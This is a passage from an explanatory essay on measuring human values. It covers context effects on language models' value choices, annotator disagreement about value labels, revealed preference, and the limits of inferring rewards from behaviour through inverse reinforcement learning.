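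Trhlik and colleagues found that changing the task affected models' choices much more than paraphrasing the question did. They collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models, which chose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. When the models compared 50 outcomes, the order of the broad categories mostly stayed the same across tasks, but the order within them often changed. The median shift in exchange rates between outcomes, such as lives in one region against lives in another, was a factor of 2.47. In the factory example, a smaller shift, from 1.5 to 2.5 hours per accident, was enough to change which option won.

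Language has a similar effect. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) reports that when eight models answered 18 dilemmas again in English translation, their value profiles moved by about 0.20 on average, and between two and six choices flipped. But Claude Opus gave less extreme answers than Claude Haiku in both languages, so a ranking of models can be more stable than the profile of any one of them.

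### What a ranking can still decide

The best argument for rankings is that the alternatives are less reliable. Trhlik and colleagues found that the broad order of outcomes stayed the same across changes of task that altered the exchange rates. Rankings are also easy to explain. Monat cites Goldstein's suggestion that people like general statements of importance because these tell others what they care about without referring to a particular set of options. Workers can discuss whether safety should come before privacy more easily than they can discuss a weight of 0.47, which makes sense only alongside its scale.

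Mistakes in the weights often don't change the choice either. In the experiment with apartments and gas plants, Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt compared the option that would win with the students' own revised weights to the one that would win with correctly adjusted weights. The winner differed in only 3 of 40 cases. The changes in range were fairly small, though, and Monat's example of the three cars shows that mistakes can seriously affect the choice when a heavily weighted value hardly varies between the options.

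A ranking can do more if people rank the swings instead of the bare values. The counting test for sets then works for scores as well. Take the scores in order of importance and keep a running total for each option. If one option's running total is never behind, that option scores at least as high with every set of weights that fits the ranking. To see why, let *d*₁, *d*₂, … be the differences between the two options' scores, starting with the most important value, and let *D*ᵢ be the sum of the first *i* differences. The difference between the weighted totals is then

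(*w*₁ − *w*₂)*D*₁ + (*w*₂ − *w*₃)*D*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*D*ₙ

No weight is larger than the one before it, so no bracket is negative. If no *D*ᵢ is negative either, the total can't be negative.

With safety scored on a scale of 0 to 6 avoided accidents, X scores 1 for safety and 0.4 for privacy, and Y scores 0.5 and 0.9. If people rank the swing in safety first, the running totals are 1 and 1.4 for X, and 0.5 and 1.4 for Y, so X wins. If they rank the swing in privacy first, Y wins in the same way. The factory can therefore choose without weights by asking people whether they would rather go from no avoided accidents to six or from no unrecorded hours to ten.

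The test won't always pick a single winner. In the camera example, suppose the team ranks the swing in privacy above the swing in awareness. The running totals are 1 and 11 for the clear picture, 6 and 12 for the blurred one, and 10 and 10 for turning the camera off. The blurred picture beats the clear one on both totals, but it trails turning the camera off on the first total and leads on the second. The machine then only has to ask the team whether privacy deserves more than 0.6 of the weight.

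## Whether a value word keeps its meaning across contexts

If a machine asks a team how much weight privacy deserves, it can reuse the answer only while the team means the same thing by "privacy". Schwartz's theory implies that one measurement should serve for many decisions, whereas Osman and d'Inverno expect a value's definition to differ between settings.

The evidence is hard to interpret because three changes can look alike. In a new context, a value may become relevant or irrelevant, matter more or less, or mean something else. Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues illustrate all three in *What Values should an Agent Align with?* Privacy is relevant to sharing information on social media, but physical health mostly isn't. Someone who usually puts freedom above safety may reverse that order in a pandemic. Privacy can mean being left alone or controlling information about oneself.

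### One choice with three explanations

Suppose the team with the video link gives privacy a weight of 0.5 while people work at their desks, and so uses the blurred picture. In its weekly meeting, the team uses the clear picture instead. There are at least three possible reasons:

- **Relevance:** people come to the meeting to be seen, so privacy doesn't apply and only awareness counts.
- **Importance:** privacy still means not being watched, but its weight falls to 0.3.
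- **Meaning:** privacy keeps its weight of 0.5, but in the meeting it means that nobody keeps a recording. The link records nothing, so every setting gets 10 for privacy.

| Situation | Clear | Blurred | Off |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the desks | 5.5 | 6 | 5 |
| Meeting, privacy irrelevant | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Meeting, privacy less important | 7.3 | 6 | 3 |
| Meeting, privacy means no recording | 10 | 8 | 5 |

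The team would choose the clear picture for the meeting whichever explanation is right, so the choice doesn't distinguish between them. The difference matters once somebody proposes recording the meetings. If the meaning has changed, the team will object. A program that attributed the change to a lower weight would predict no objection and might start recording.

### Value lists made for one topic

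Liscio and colleagues developed a method called Axies for finding the values that matter in a particular context. It starts from a large collection of people's opinions about one topic and works as follows:

1. Three annotators read opinions separately. After each opinion, they can add a value with some keywords or revise one they already have. A program picks the next opinion to be as different as possible from those the group has seen and from the values the annotator has listed.
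2. Each annotator stops when several new opinions in a row have changed nothing.
3. The three combine their lists. The program shows them the most similar pair of values first, and they merge the two, reword them or keep them as they are.
4. They write a goal for each value that says what holding it means in this context.

Six researchers who work on values split into two groups, and each group listed the values it found in people's opinions on two topics. The topics were the lifting of Covid-19 restrictions in the Netherlands, with 59,461 opinions, and the energy policy of a Dutch municipality, with 3,221. Each researcher read for a little over an hour per topic, and each group took nearly two hours to combine its members' lists. The four combined lists have between 9 and 14 values each. For example, a Covid list includes mental health and economic security, and an energy list includes landscape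 preservation and energy independence.

Two policy experts then rated how much it would help a policymaker to know citizens' preferences about each value. They rated each topic's own values higher than the other topic's values or Schwartz's ten. Next, 72 crowd workers labelled opinions with values from either an Axies list or Schwartz's. They used the Axies values more often and agreed about them more. Agreement was fair for many Axies values and substantial for a few, but it was poor for most of Schwartz's values and fair for only two. The energy lists were longer than Schwartz's, so having fewer labels to choose from can't explain the result. However, workers found Schwartz's values clearer than the energy values.

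These results are mainly about relevance, because that is what the experts rated. The better agreement shows that people find narrow definitions easier to apply, which could be true even if the broad words never changed their meaning. "Fairness" would have been a good test, since it was on one of the Covid lists and one of the energy lists. But the workers labelled different opinions for the two topics, so any difference in their use of the word could have come from the opinions.

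### How far people agree about the values in a text

People who read the same text often find different values in it, which suggests that value words don't have one clear meaning. Pretnar Žagar's *Agree to Disagree* describes an experiment in which colleagues labelled 140 parliamentary speeches that mentioned AI, using up to three of 67 values for each. Two of the seven sets of speeches had more than one annotator, and agreement on those was poor by every measure except one, which reached "fair" for the Finnish speeches.

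Some of the reasons the annotators disagreed have little to do with meaning. The list allowed about 50,000 combinations of labels, and if one annotator chose "compassion" and another chose "empathy", that counted as a disagreement. One annotator declined to label 7 of 20 speeches, but another labelled most of those 7. The annotators also hadn't decided whether to label only the speaker's values or also those of the people the speaker was arguing against.

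In one of the speeches, a British member of parliament who hated driving defended driverless cars against colleagues who enjoyed it. Pretnar Žagar points out that both sides could claim to promote independence but mean different things by it, one keeping control away from machines and the other letting machines do a chore. A program that recorded "independence" for both would fail to capture their disagreement.

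In the largest of these studies, *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025), 1,079 Americans rated how strongly posts on X expressed each of Schwartz's 19 values, from 0 to 6. After completing some training and passing a short test, each participant rated 30 of the 5,211 posts. For each post, the researchers compared how two people ranked the 19 values, using a correlation where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

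| Compared with one person's ratings | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on posts that people agreed about | 0.294 |
| A model adjusted to that person | 0.334 |

These figures understate how much people agree. If two people each find one value in a post, but a different one, their correlation is slightly negative even though they agree that the other 17 are absent. If both find no values, the post drops out of the calculation. Still, people do disagree about some values. One post said that not all disabilities are visible, and everybody who rated it thought it strongly expressed concern for others and did not express tradition. They disagreed about humility, which some saw in the post because they read it as a reminder not to judge by appearances.

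### More context, larger models and moral knowledge

Programs that detect values face the same difficulty. Engineers can give them more text, more computing power or explicit definitions, and Yeste and Rosso (2026) varied these separately in *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*. The programs had to identify which of the 19 values, if any, a sentence from a news article or political manifesto expresses. About half express none.

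Two of the models were versions of DeBERTa, a fairly small language model, which the researchers trained on labelled sentences. The other three were much larger chatbots that received only instructions and short definitions. The "moral knowledge" came from 58 short notes on what the values mean and how to tell similar ones apart. A program added the two notes closest to the text. Scores are macro-F1, which has a maximum of 1, balances wrong labels against missed ones, and counts all 19 values equally.

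| Model | Sentence only | Sentence and notes | Whole document | Document and notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, base | 0.260 | 0.273 | 0.285 | 0.314 |
| DeBERTa, large | 0.242 | 0.258 | 0.280 | 0.294 |
| Gemma, 12 billion parameters | 0.198 | 0.219 | 0.181 | 0.202 |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 0.215 | 0.241 | 0.171 | 0.194 |
| Mistral, 123 billion | 0.208 | 0.236 | 0.202 | 0.220 |

Giving the trained models the whole document raised their scores by 0.025 and 0.038, but doing the same for the chatbots lowered theirs. More text didn't always help the trained models, though. Adding two sentences on either side lowered the large DeBERTa's score to 0.207. Size helped little, as the larger DeBERTa did worse than the smaller one and the best chatbot score was 0.241. But the chatbots weren't trained on the task, so their scores don't show how well large models could do with training.

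The notes raised every model's score by 0.013 to 0.030, but for different reasons. When Yeste and Rosso replaced the two chosen notes with random ones, the smaller DeBERTa still scored 0.311 on whole documents, almost as much as with the chosen notes. Training it with definitions was apparently enough, even if they weren't relevant. Gemma gained almost nothing from random notes on whole documents, so it needed the relevant ones.

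One sentence in the data reports a minister's argument that keeping up living standards requires immigration. The smaller DeBERTa labelled it "caring" when given only the sentence. When it also had the document and notes on the security of society, it chose "societal security", which matches the label in the data. The context settled which value the minister was appealing to, but the definition of "security" stayed the same throughout. The experiment shows that a sentence needs context, but it doesn't show that a value word changes its meaning. Scores near 0.3 may also be partly due to the labels, because a program can't closely match a single set of answers if people would have given several.

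### People's answers in concrete situations

Asking people about their own values is a more direct test than labelling other people's texts. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) does this with Re3Culture, a dataset covering more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants completed a questionnaire with 21 of Schwartz's portraits. They also picked realistic questions that they considered important and distinctive in their culture. For each question they chose the relevant values, ranked them and wrote an answer.

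The researchers used a language model to translate the chosen values into Schwartz's ten so that they could compare the two rankings. When a participant had ranked one value above another for a particular question, their questionnaire answers predicted the order about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

This comparison used only values that the participant had chosen for the question, so irrelevant values can't explain the poor result. Measurement error probably explains some of it, because the 21-portrait questionnaire is the least reliable of Schwartz's and the translation adds more errors. The order may also depend on how much of each value was at stake, as with the language models' choices in different professional domains, even if a person's general priorities never change.

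Rankings also varied by topic. On a normalised scale, conformity scored 0.201 and self-direction 0.153 in questions about law, rights and social justice. In questions about personal life choices, conformity scored 0.115 and self-direction 0.361. Yao and colleagues conclude that a single profile can't capture this, which seems right. But these averages could reflect how often people found a value relevant or how highly they ranked it. They also don't show whether "conformity" meant the same thing in both topics.

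An earlier experiment, *Revisiting the Trans-situationality of Values in Schwartz’s Portrait Values Questionnaire* (2019), found a weaker effect of context. Its respondents seemed to have one general set of values, but their priorities depended somewhat on which part of life they were thinking about. Both results can be true, because a questionnaire about work or family is far less specific than a question about one decision.

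*Value Faces* (2026) gives more direct evidence of a change in meaning. Participants reviewed their chats from different relationships, using a system that scored the chats on Schwartz's values. One participant said that the same value could stand for different things depending on the context. Another saw benevolence rise in his chats with a friend and connected this with growing formality. He said that "our friendship would be better if we were less benevolent towards each other". Schwartz defines benevolence as caring about others' welfare, but the participant can hardly have meant that the two friends should care less about each other's welfare. However, the system may have mistaken politeness for benevolence, in which case the label was wrong and the meaning of the word did not change.

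### From questionnaire to conflict in language models

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, tested whether a questionnaire predicts how ten language models handle conflicts between values. They took 12 pairs of opposed values from Schwartz's circle and outlined three dilemmas for each pair. In one, an athlete about to break a world record sees a rival collapse. GPT-4o turned the outlines into 1,440 questions. Some were neutral, and others added time pressure, a role to play or an argument for or against a value. GPT-4o also scored each answer from 1 to 6 for how closely its author resembled someone who holds the value.

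The ten models scored on average 0.99 lower on conformity in the neutral dilemmas than on a questionnaire of 40 portraits, and 0.78 higher on tradition. Conformity fell in nine models, and tradition rose in all ten. Benevolence and self-direction also rose, by about 0.65 each, while universalism fell by 0.53. The scores are centred, so some values had to fall if others rose. Time pressure changed the order again, lowering tradition by 0.54 and raising security by 0.58.

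Zhang and colleagues interpret the first shift as a move from abstract ideals to pragmatic priorities, but a change in what the words covered could also explain it. In the questionnaire, each model had to compare a portrait with the guidelines it was trained to follow. A model is likely to report a close match with a conformity portrait of somebody who always obeys rules, and a poor match with a tradition portrait of somebody devout. In the dilemmas, the model had to decide what the people in a story should do. It can advise someone to respect a family custom even though its own guidelines don't cover religion, or to defy convention even though it follows rules itself.

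Conformity and tradition were each set against self-direction, stimulation and hedonism, so the opposing values don't explain the difference. But the stories differed, and GPT-4o may have written them so that customs seemed worth keeping and conformity looked like timidity. It would then have judged the answers using the same idea of conformity. The study therefore can't show whether the ten models changed their priorities or GPT-4o gave the words different meanings from those in the questionnaire.

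To check GPT-4o's judging, the researchers had three students score 150 answers. GPT-4o's scores correlated with theirs at 0.748, about as well as the students' scores correlated with one another (0.760). This is good evidence that GPT-4o ranks answers roughly as people do. But Zhang and colleagues calculated the correlations separately for each value, so the correlations would be the same even if GPT-4o marked every answer about conformity one point too low. That error could produce a shift as large as the one they found. The students also scored only answers, so we can't tell from their scores whether the stories treated both values fairly. Stories written and scored by people would be a better test.

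### Noise or a real difference in meaning

When annotators disagree about the values in a text, researchers can treat the disagreement as noise and average it away, or as information about how people understand the values. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls variation "noise" when it hides a true label, as when annotators are inattentive or instructions are unclear, and "signal" when it arises because annotators have to draw on their own beliefs and experience.

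Some disagreement about values is clearly noise. Annotators who skip difficult speeches, or who haven't agreed whose values to label, would probably agree more with better instructions. Reliability among the policy experts who rated the Axies values rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.74, after they discussed the task. Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, found that text complexity is one of the features that trigger disagreement, as one would expect if people sometimes misread complex texts.

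In Epstein and colleagues' study, people agreed more with the average of the other raters than with any one of them. This doesn't show that averaging works, because it would happen whether or not people understand humility in the same way. If they understand it differently, the average still lies closer to most of them than a randomly chosen person does.

Patterns in how people disagree are better evidence. For 8 of the 19 values, people who held the value more strongly rated posts differently on it. Epstein and colleagues could also predict a person's ratings better after asking 25 extra questions about other posts, which wouldn't work if the person's deviations were random. Some of the improvement may come from additional training data, because the personal model learned from 3,000 posts and the general one from only 600.

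Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025), in *Will Annotators Disagree?*, trained models to predict which arguments would divide four annotators. One argument for a multi-party system was that it would bring in fresh ideas. One annotator connected this with universalism, since such a system gives everyone a chance, and another with achievement and personal security, since it might solve problems better. The best model had an F1 score of 0.80, compared with 0.51 for random guesses. Disagreement therefore depends on the text, not just on annotator fatigue. This doesn't prove that the annotators understood the value words differently, because a vaguely worded argument would also divide people who define every value in the same way.

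*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) analyses hate speech data in which annotators had to highlight the words that justified their label. Most pairs who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive had highlighted largely the same words, and some had highlighted exactly the same ones, so they evidently drew the line between the two labels in different places. Eye movements may also help explain such disagreements, since Alacam, Hoeken and colleagues (2025) found in *Disentangling Subjectivity and Uncertainty for Hate Speech Annotation and Modeling using Gaze* that they give clues to both personal judgement and uncertainty.

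On balance, modellers shouldn't average disagreement away by default. Keeping only the majority label discards stable differences along with mistakes, whereas a modeller who keeps the individual labels can still average them later. But a stable difference isn't necessarily a difference in meaning. Two people may agree on which posts are humbler but disagree on how humble a post must be for the label to apply. Epstein and colleagues compared the order of values within each post, so their correlations can't separate these cases. Asking people to rank many posts by humility alone would separate them, because people who differ only in where they draw the line would produce the same ranking.

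### Separating meaning from importance

To separate the explanations of the team's choice, a researcher has to vary the possible meanings of privacy independently. Let seclusion be a score for not being watched, and control a score for deciding what happens to recordings. A setting's total is then

U = *w* × (*m* × seclusion + (1 − *m*) × control) + (1 − *w*) × awareness

Here *w* is the importance of privacy, and *m* says how far "privacy" means seclusion. The original camera settings can't reveal *m*, because they differ in seclusion but not in control. The researcher therefore adds settings that record people, and asks how many points of awareness the team would give up for full seclusion and, separately, for full control. The sum of the two answers depends only on *w*, and their ratio only on *m*. These are invented results, with every score running from 0 to 10:

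| Situation | Given up for seclusion | Given up for control | *w* | *m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the desks | 8 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Meeting, privacy less important | 4 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.8 |
| Meeting, privacy has a new meaning | 2 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Meeting, privacy irrelevant | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

As in Osman and d'Inverno's taxonomy, a zero could also mean that privacy applies but people don't care about it, so the researcher has to ask which. The method also assumes that awareness matters equally in both situations. If people care less about awareness in the meeting, they will give up more of it for everything, and privacy will seem to have become more important. A second yardstick, such as money or time, would help detect this.

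The third row could also be read as a change in the importance of two narrower values, seclusion and control, with no change in meaning. Any change in meaning can be redescribed this way if the list of values is fine enough. But the difference matters in practice for a program that stores a single weight for "privacy", because changing that weight can't produce the third row.

The same people should also rate how private various scenes are in each context, without choosing between them. If their choices suggest a new meaning but their ratings don't, what changed may be how they respond to the question. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) allows for this in its model by separating people's commitments from the process that turns them into answers. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) tested measurement invariance across cultures in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual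 Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, and the same kind of test could compare one group's answers in two contexts.

People should rate some of the scenes again a few weeks later. If their new ratings differ from their own earlier ones as much as from other people's, the disagreement is mostly noise. If each person repeats their earlier ratings but people still rank the scenes differently from one another, they probably mean different things by "privacy", and the program should store more than one definition.

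## Why behaviour alone does not show what a person values

Researchers who want to know what a team values can ask its members or watch what they do. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of demand on purchases alone, without claims about shoppers' minds. A shopper who buys tea when coffee costs the same has revealed a preference for tea.

Samuelson's idea has two big advantages. Anyone can check a record of purchases, unlike a feeling. Choices also involve giving something up. People who pay extra for an electric car give up whatever else the money could have bought, but they could tick "very important" beside "the environment" on a survey without giving up anything.

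*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives a good example of what economists can do with such records. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, so it has little experience of lower taxes. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues inferred drivers' preferences from how they bought, kept and sold cars under the existing tax. They then calculated that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions.

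### Samuelson's condition and Sen's apple

Choices can reveal a preference only if they are consistent with each other. Samuelson's condition, now called the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that someone who picks A when B is available must never pick B when A is available. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended it to longer chains of choices, so that someone whose choices reveal a preference for A over B and for B over C must not also reveal a preference for C over A.

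The team with the video link seems to violate the condition, because it uses the blurred picture at the desks and the clear one in meetings, although both are always available. We can avoid the violation by treating "clear picture at the desks" and "clear picture in a meeting" as different options, but the team's choices don't show whether we should.

The economist Amartya Sen used a similar case to criticise the whole approach. A dinner guest who would like an apple sees only one left in the bowl and politely takes nothing. If there were two, the guest would take one. Adding a second apple therefore makes the guest switch from nothing to the first apple, which violates Samuelson's condition even though the guest's behaviour makes sense. An economist can restore consistency by treating "the last apple" as a different option from "one of two apples", but this requires knowing that people consider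 it rude to take the last one.

Sen's objection also applies to people whose choices are consistent. Someone who always takes the smaller of two apples may like small apples, think it rude to take the large one, or be acting out of habit. The first two explanations involve different values, and the third may involve none. A shop can ignore the difference when deciding which apples to stock, but it matters when a machine picks an apple for this person to eat alone, because someone who took the small one out of politeness might then prefer the large one.

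### Inferring a reward from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, infers the reward function from behaviour. It can learn from what people already do, so nobody has to compare answers, as people do for the reward models behind chatbots.

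The usual version assumes that people choose well but with some randomness. The total value of action *a* in situation *s* is its immediate reward plus the expected value of what follows, which a discount factor β between 0 and 1 reduces:

Q(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + β × (expected value of the next situation)

The probability that the person chooses *a* is then

P(*a* in *s*) = e^(Q(*s*, *a*)/σ) / (the sum of e^(Q(*s*, *a*′)/σ) over all available actions *a*′)

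The number σ measures how erratic the person is. With two actions and σ = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with Q in place of the reward. The program searches for the reward function that makes the observed choices most probable.

This can work on a large scale. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million trips to learn what Google Maps users care about in a route, such as traffic, distance, hills and scenery. It improved the quality of the recommended routes by 16–24%.

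However, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Suppose a student studies on three evenings out of four because of an exam. Studying loses one point for effort but gains 2.1 points of expected future benefit. This puts it 1.1 points ahead of resting, so the student chooses it with probability 0.75. The program could instead use the logarithm of each action's probability as its reward, which is −0.29 for studying and −1.39 for resting. This method fits any behaviour perfectly, but here it implies that the student studies for its own sake and not because of the exam.

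The two rewards imply different behaviour if the university cancels the exam. Under the first, studying now takes effort and brings no benefit, so the student studies on about 27% of evenings, while under the second the student studies as often as before. A program that only has to imitate the student this term can use either reward, but one that has to advise the student after the cancellation needs the right one.

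### One set of choices, three explanations

The student in this example chooses fairly well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that inferring a reward is much harder when people may also choose badly. They model a person as a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, *p*(*R*), and has to infer both *R* and *p* from it.

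Suppose a member of the team always uses the blurred picture at the desk, the clear one in meetings and no picture at lunch. At least three explanations fit:

| Situation | Choice | Picks the best, reward *R* | Picks the worst, reward −*R* | Fixed habits, no reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk | Blurred | Blurred 1, others 0 | Blurred −1, others 0 | All 0 |
| Meeting | Clear | Clear 1, others 0 | Clear −1, others 0 | All 0 |
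| Lunch | Off | Off 1, others 0 | Off −1, others 0 | All 0 |

The first planner picks the option with the highest reward, and the second picks the one with the lowest. The third follows the list in the second column regardless of the rewards. All three predict every choice correctly, but what a machine should do depends on which explanation is right. Under the first, it should keep the picture blurred at the desk. Under the second, it should use any other setting, and under the third, the setting doesn't matter.

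Watching this person for longer would not help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, and the three explanations still fit. In fact, any reward function fits any behaviour if we choose a suitable planner.

Sometimes two conflicting explanations of a person's behaviour are both plausible. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, and she stays in even though Bob is betting confidently. She may want the money and have worked out that Bob is unlikely to hold those cards. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he will. The two explanations give her exactly opposite rewards in this hand, but staying in is sensible under both.

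### Why the simplest explanation need not be true

Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. They argue that the razor favours the wrong explanations:

1. Any pair that fits must produce the person's behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than a description of that behaviour.
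2. The three pairs in the table need little more than that description. The habits pair just repeats it, and the other two add a short instruction to pick the highest or lowest number. They are therefore close to the simplest possible.
3. The true pair also has to say which choices are mistakes, and how large they are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true account of these people would have to include that difference.

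Favouring simpler explanations also doesn't distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite, even if someone has already found the true reward and planner. Reversing both leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds only a minus sign or two to the program.

The first two steps hold for ordinary programming languages, although someone could invent a language in which the true pair has a one-character name. The third step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples instead of a proof. They also consider requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, which would exclude all three pairs in the table. But this would still allow a program that attributes behaviour to habit in half of the situations and to reward in the other half, which is no more believable.

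People still routinely guess what others want, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which they call normative because observation alone can't supply them. A machine would need such assumptions too, so the practical question is which ones to choose and how much harm a slightly wrong one would do.

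### Assuming a model of human error

The most common choice is the formula above, which assumes that people make mistakes at random, and serious ones less often. This excludes an agent who always chooses the worst option. But many human errors are systematic. Under this formula, someone who repeatedly snoozes the alarm and misses breakfast will seem not to care much about breakfast.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that a program that infers values from behaviour tolerates no error in its assumption about people's rationality if it assumes they are perfectly rational, but tolerates many kinds of error if it assumes they are noisily rational. For example, a program that assumes noisy rationality can misjudge how erratic people are and still infer the correct ranking of ways to behave.

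Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the distance between the true reward and the reward a program infers from behaviour. Their scale runs from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rewards rank all ways of behaving identically and 0.5 means that they are nearly unrelated. If the program uses a slightly wrong discount factor, or a slightly wrong model of what actions lead to, the distance cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests that this is likely to apply to most models of behaviour.

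Such an error can arise when someone borrows €90 and repays €100 a year later. If a euro next year is worth 89 cents to them today, they gain €1. An observer who assumes 91 cents calculates a loss of €1 and may conclude that the borrower wanted to do the lender a favour. That mistake is tiny, but the theorem allows for rewards in which gains and losses of this kind outweigh everything else. Estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely, so observers can't expect to get the discount rate exactly right.

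These are worst cases, so they show that a small error can ruin the result, but not that it usually will. Skalse and Abate note that ruling out some reward functions in advance might avoid the problem. Doing so would add another assumption about what people want, and the true reward function would have to be among those that remain.

More recent work makes the assumptions more realistic. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that several earlier models of human error assume that a person's behaviour never changes. It studies people who are still learning what to do, whose early choices are poor evidence of what they want. But *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that if every action has some chance of occurring, the standard model can always find a reward that explains the behaviour, even when the model is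 wrong. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the program has found the person's own reward.

### Observing many settings

Another approach is to observe people in more than one environment. If the university cancelled the exam, the student's behaviour afterwards would show whether they valued studying for its own sake. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Haoyang Cao and colleagues that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward, except for a constant that does not affect any choice.

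The proof assumes that the person follows the noisy-choice formula and wants the same things in both environments. Armstrong and Mindermann question the first assumption, since the three explanations in the table can fit any number of environments. The second is doubtful because people's priorities can differ between topics, as the study of participants in four Asian countries suggested.

Behaviour also depends on what a person believes. A driver who avoids the motorway may enjoy the scenery on the back roads or may wrongly believe that the motorway is closed. Economists often assume that people's beliefs are accurate, which lets them infer what people value from what they do. Researchers can also assume the values and infer the beliefs. One group assumed that professional tennis players want to win and inferred what servers believe about where to aim. Inferring values and beliefs together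 is much harder. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how uncertain an agent's beliefs about the world remain even when we know its behaviour.

Rawat and Rust mention recent proofs that certain forecasts are the same under every reward that fits the data. Researchers who need only those forecasts don't have to find the true reward or settle what people value.

### Using what people say

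A third reply is to treat people's statements and justifications as evidence too. If the team member who turns the camera off at lunch says "I don't want people watching me eat", few observers would still think they do it to make themselves miserable.

Talking is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument covers it. An agent that always picks the option it values least might also always say the opposite of what it wants. Statements help only if we assume that people usually mean what they say and have some insight into their reasons. That assumption seems much safer than any formula for human error, but it has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which changing the order of survey questions changed people's answers about their own values, and in which people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument.

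Statements can also help a program learn what behaviour left unclear. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) starts from the fact that people don't attend to everything equally when they show a robot how to do a task. Someone who carries a cup carelessly past a laptop may not have thought about the laptop, but a standard program would conclude that they don't mind spilling coffee on it. The paper's method directs the person's attention to the features the first demonstrations left unclear, then collects new demonstrations and treats them as more reliable on those features. The paper sets the reliability levels using simulated human feedback, so they may not match real people.

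### Learning what values mean and how much they count

Like a utility function, a reward function doesn't show which values produced its numbers. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) describe a program that first learns what each value means in a setting, and then how much weight each person gives it. In their running example, a driver chooses between routes that differ in efficiency and sustainability, and each route's total score is a weighted sum of its scores on those two values.

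The program needs people's judgements to learn what each value means. People compare pairs of routes on one value at a time and say how much better one is, and a neural network learns scores that reproduce these comparisons. The program learns the weights from observed driving alone. It starts with arbitrary weights, calculates how a driver with those weights would behave, and adjusts them until the simulated driver uses each road about as often as the real one.

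The researchers tested the method on two simulations. In the first, firefighters balance professionalism, which means following good practice, against proximity, which here means saving lives whatever the danger. The program recovered the weights to within 0.002 and predicted more than 99% of the firefighters' preferences between random courses of action. In the second, drivers cross a network of 714 road segments based on Shanghai and care about sustainability, comfort and efficiency, in that order in this table:

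| True weights | Learned weights | Preferences predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.009, 0.982, 0.009 | 99.8% |
| 0.33, 0, 0.67 | 0.409, 0.017, 0.574 | 98.1% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |

The driver in the last row doesn't care about sustainability at all, but the program gives it a weight of 0.148. The program still reproduces this driver's routes perfectly, because faster roads in the simulation also tend to use less fuel, and many combinations of weights lead to the same routes. If the driver later bought an electric car and this link weakened, the program might choose a slower route to save energy, even though the driver doesn't care about that.

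Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues make strong assumptions: everyone understands each value the same way, the weights are positive and enter a simple sum, and people choose rationally according to their values, with habits and other motives only breaking ties. The simulated firefighters and drivers satisfied these assumptions by design. The program also had access to their complete behaviour, but it would have to estimate real people's behaviour from a sample of journeys. The tests show that the method works if its assumptions are true, but the researchers have not yet tried it on real sequences of decisions.

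The method is promising mainly because it doesn't rely on behaviour alone. The program learns what sustainability means from people's own comparisons, and the assumption of rationality rules out perverse explanations of their behaviour. It infers only the weights from watching people, and the weights are what it got wrong when two values were correlated.

### Asking when choices and reasons disagree

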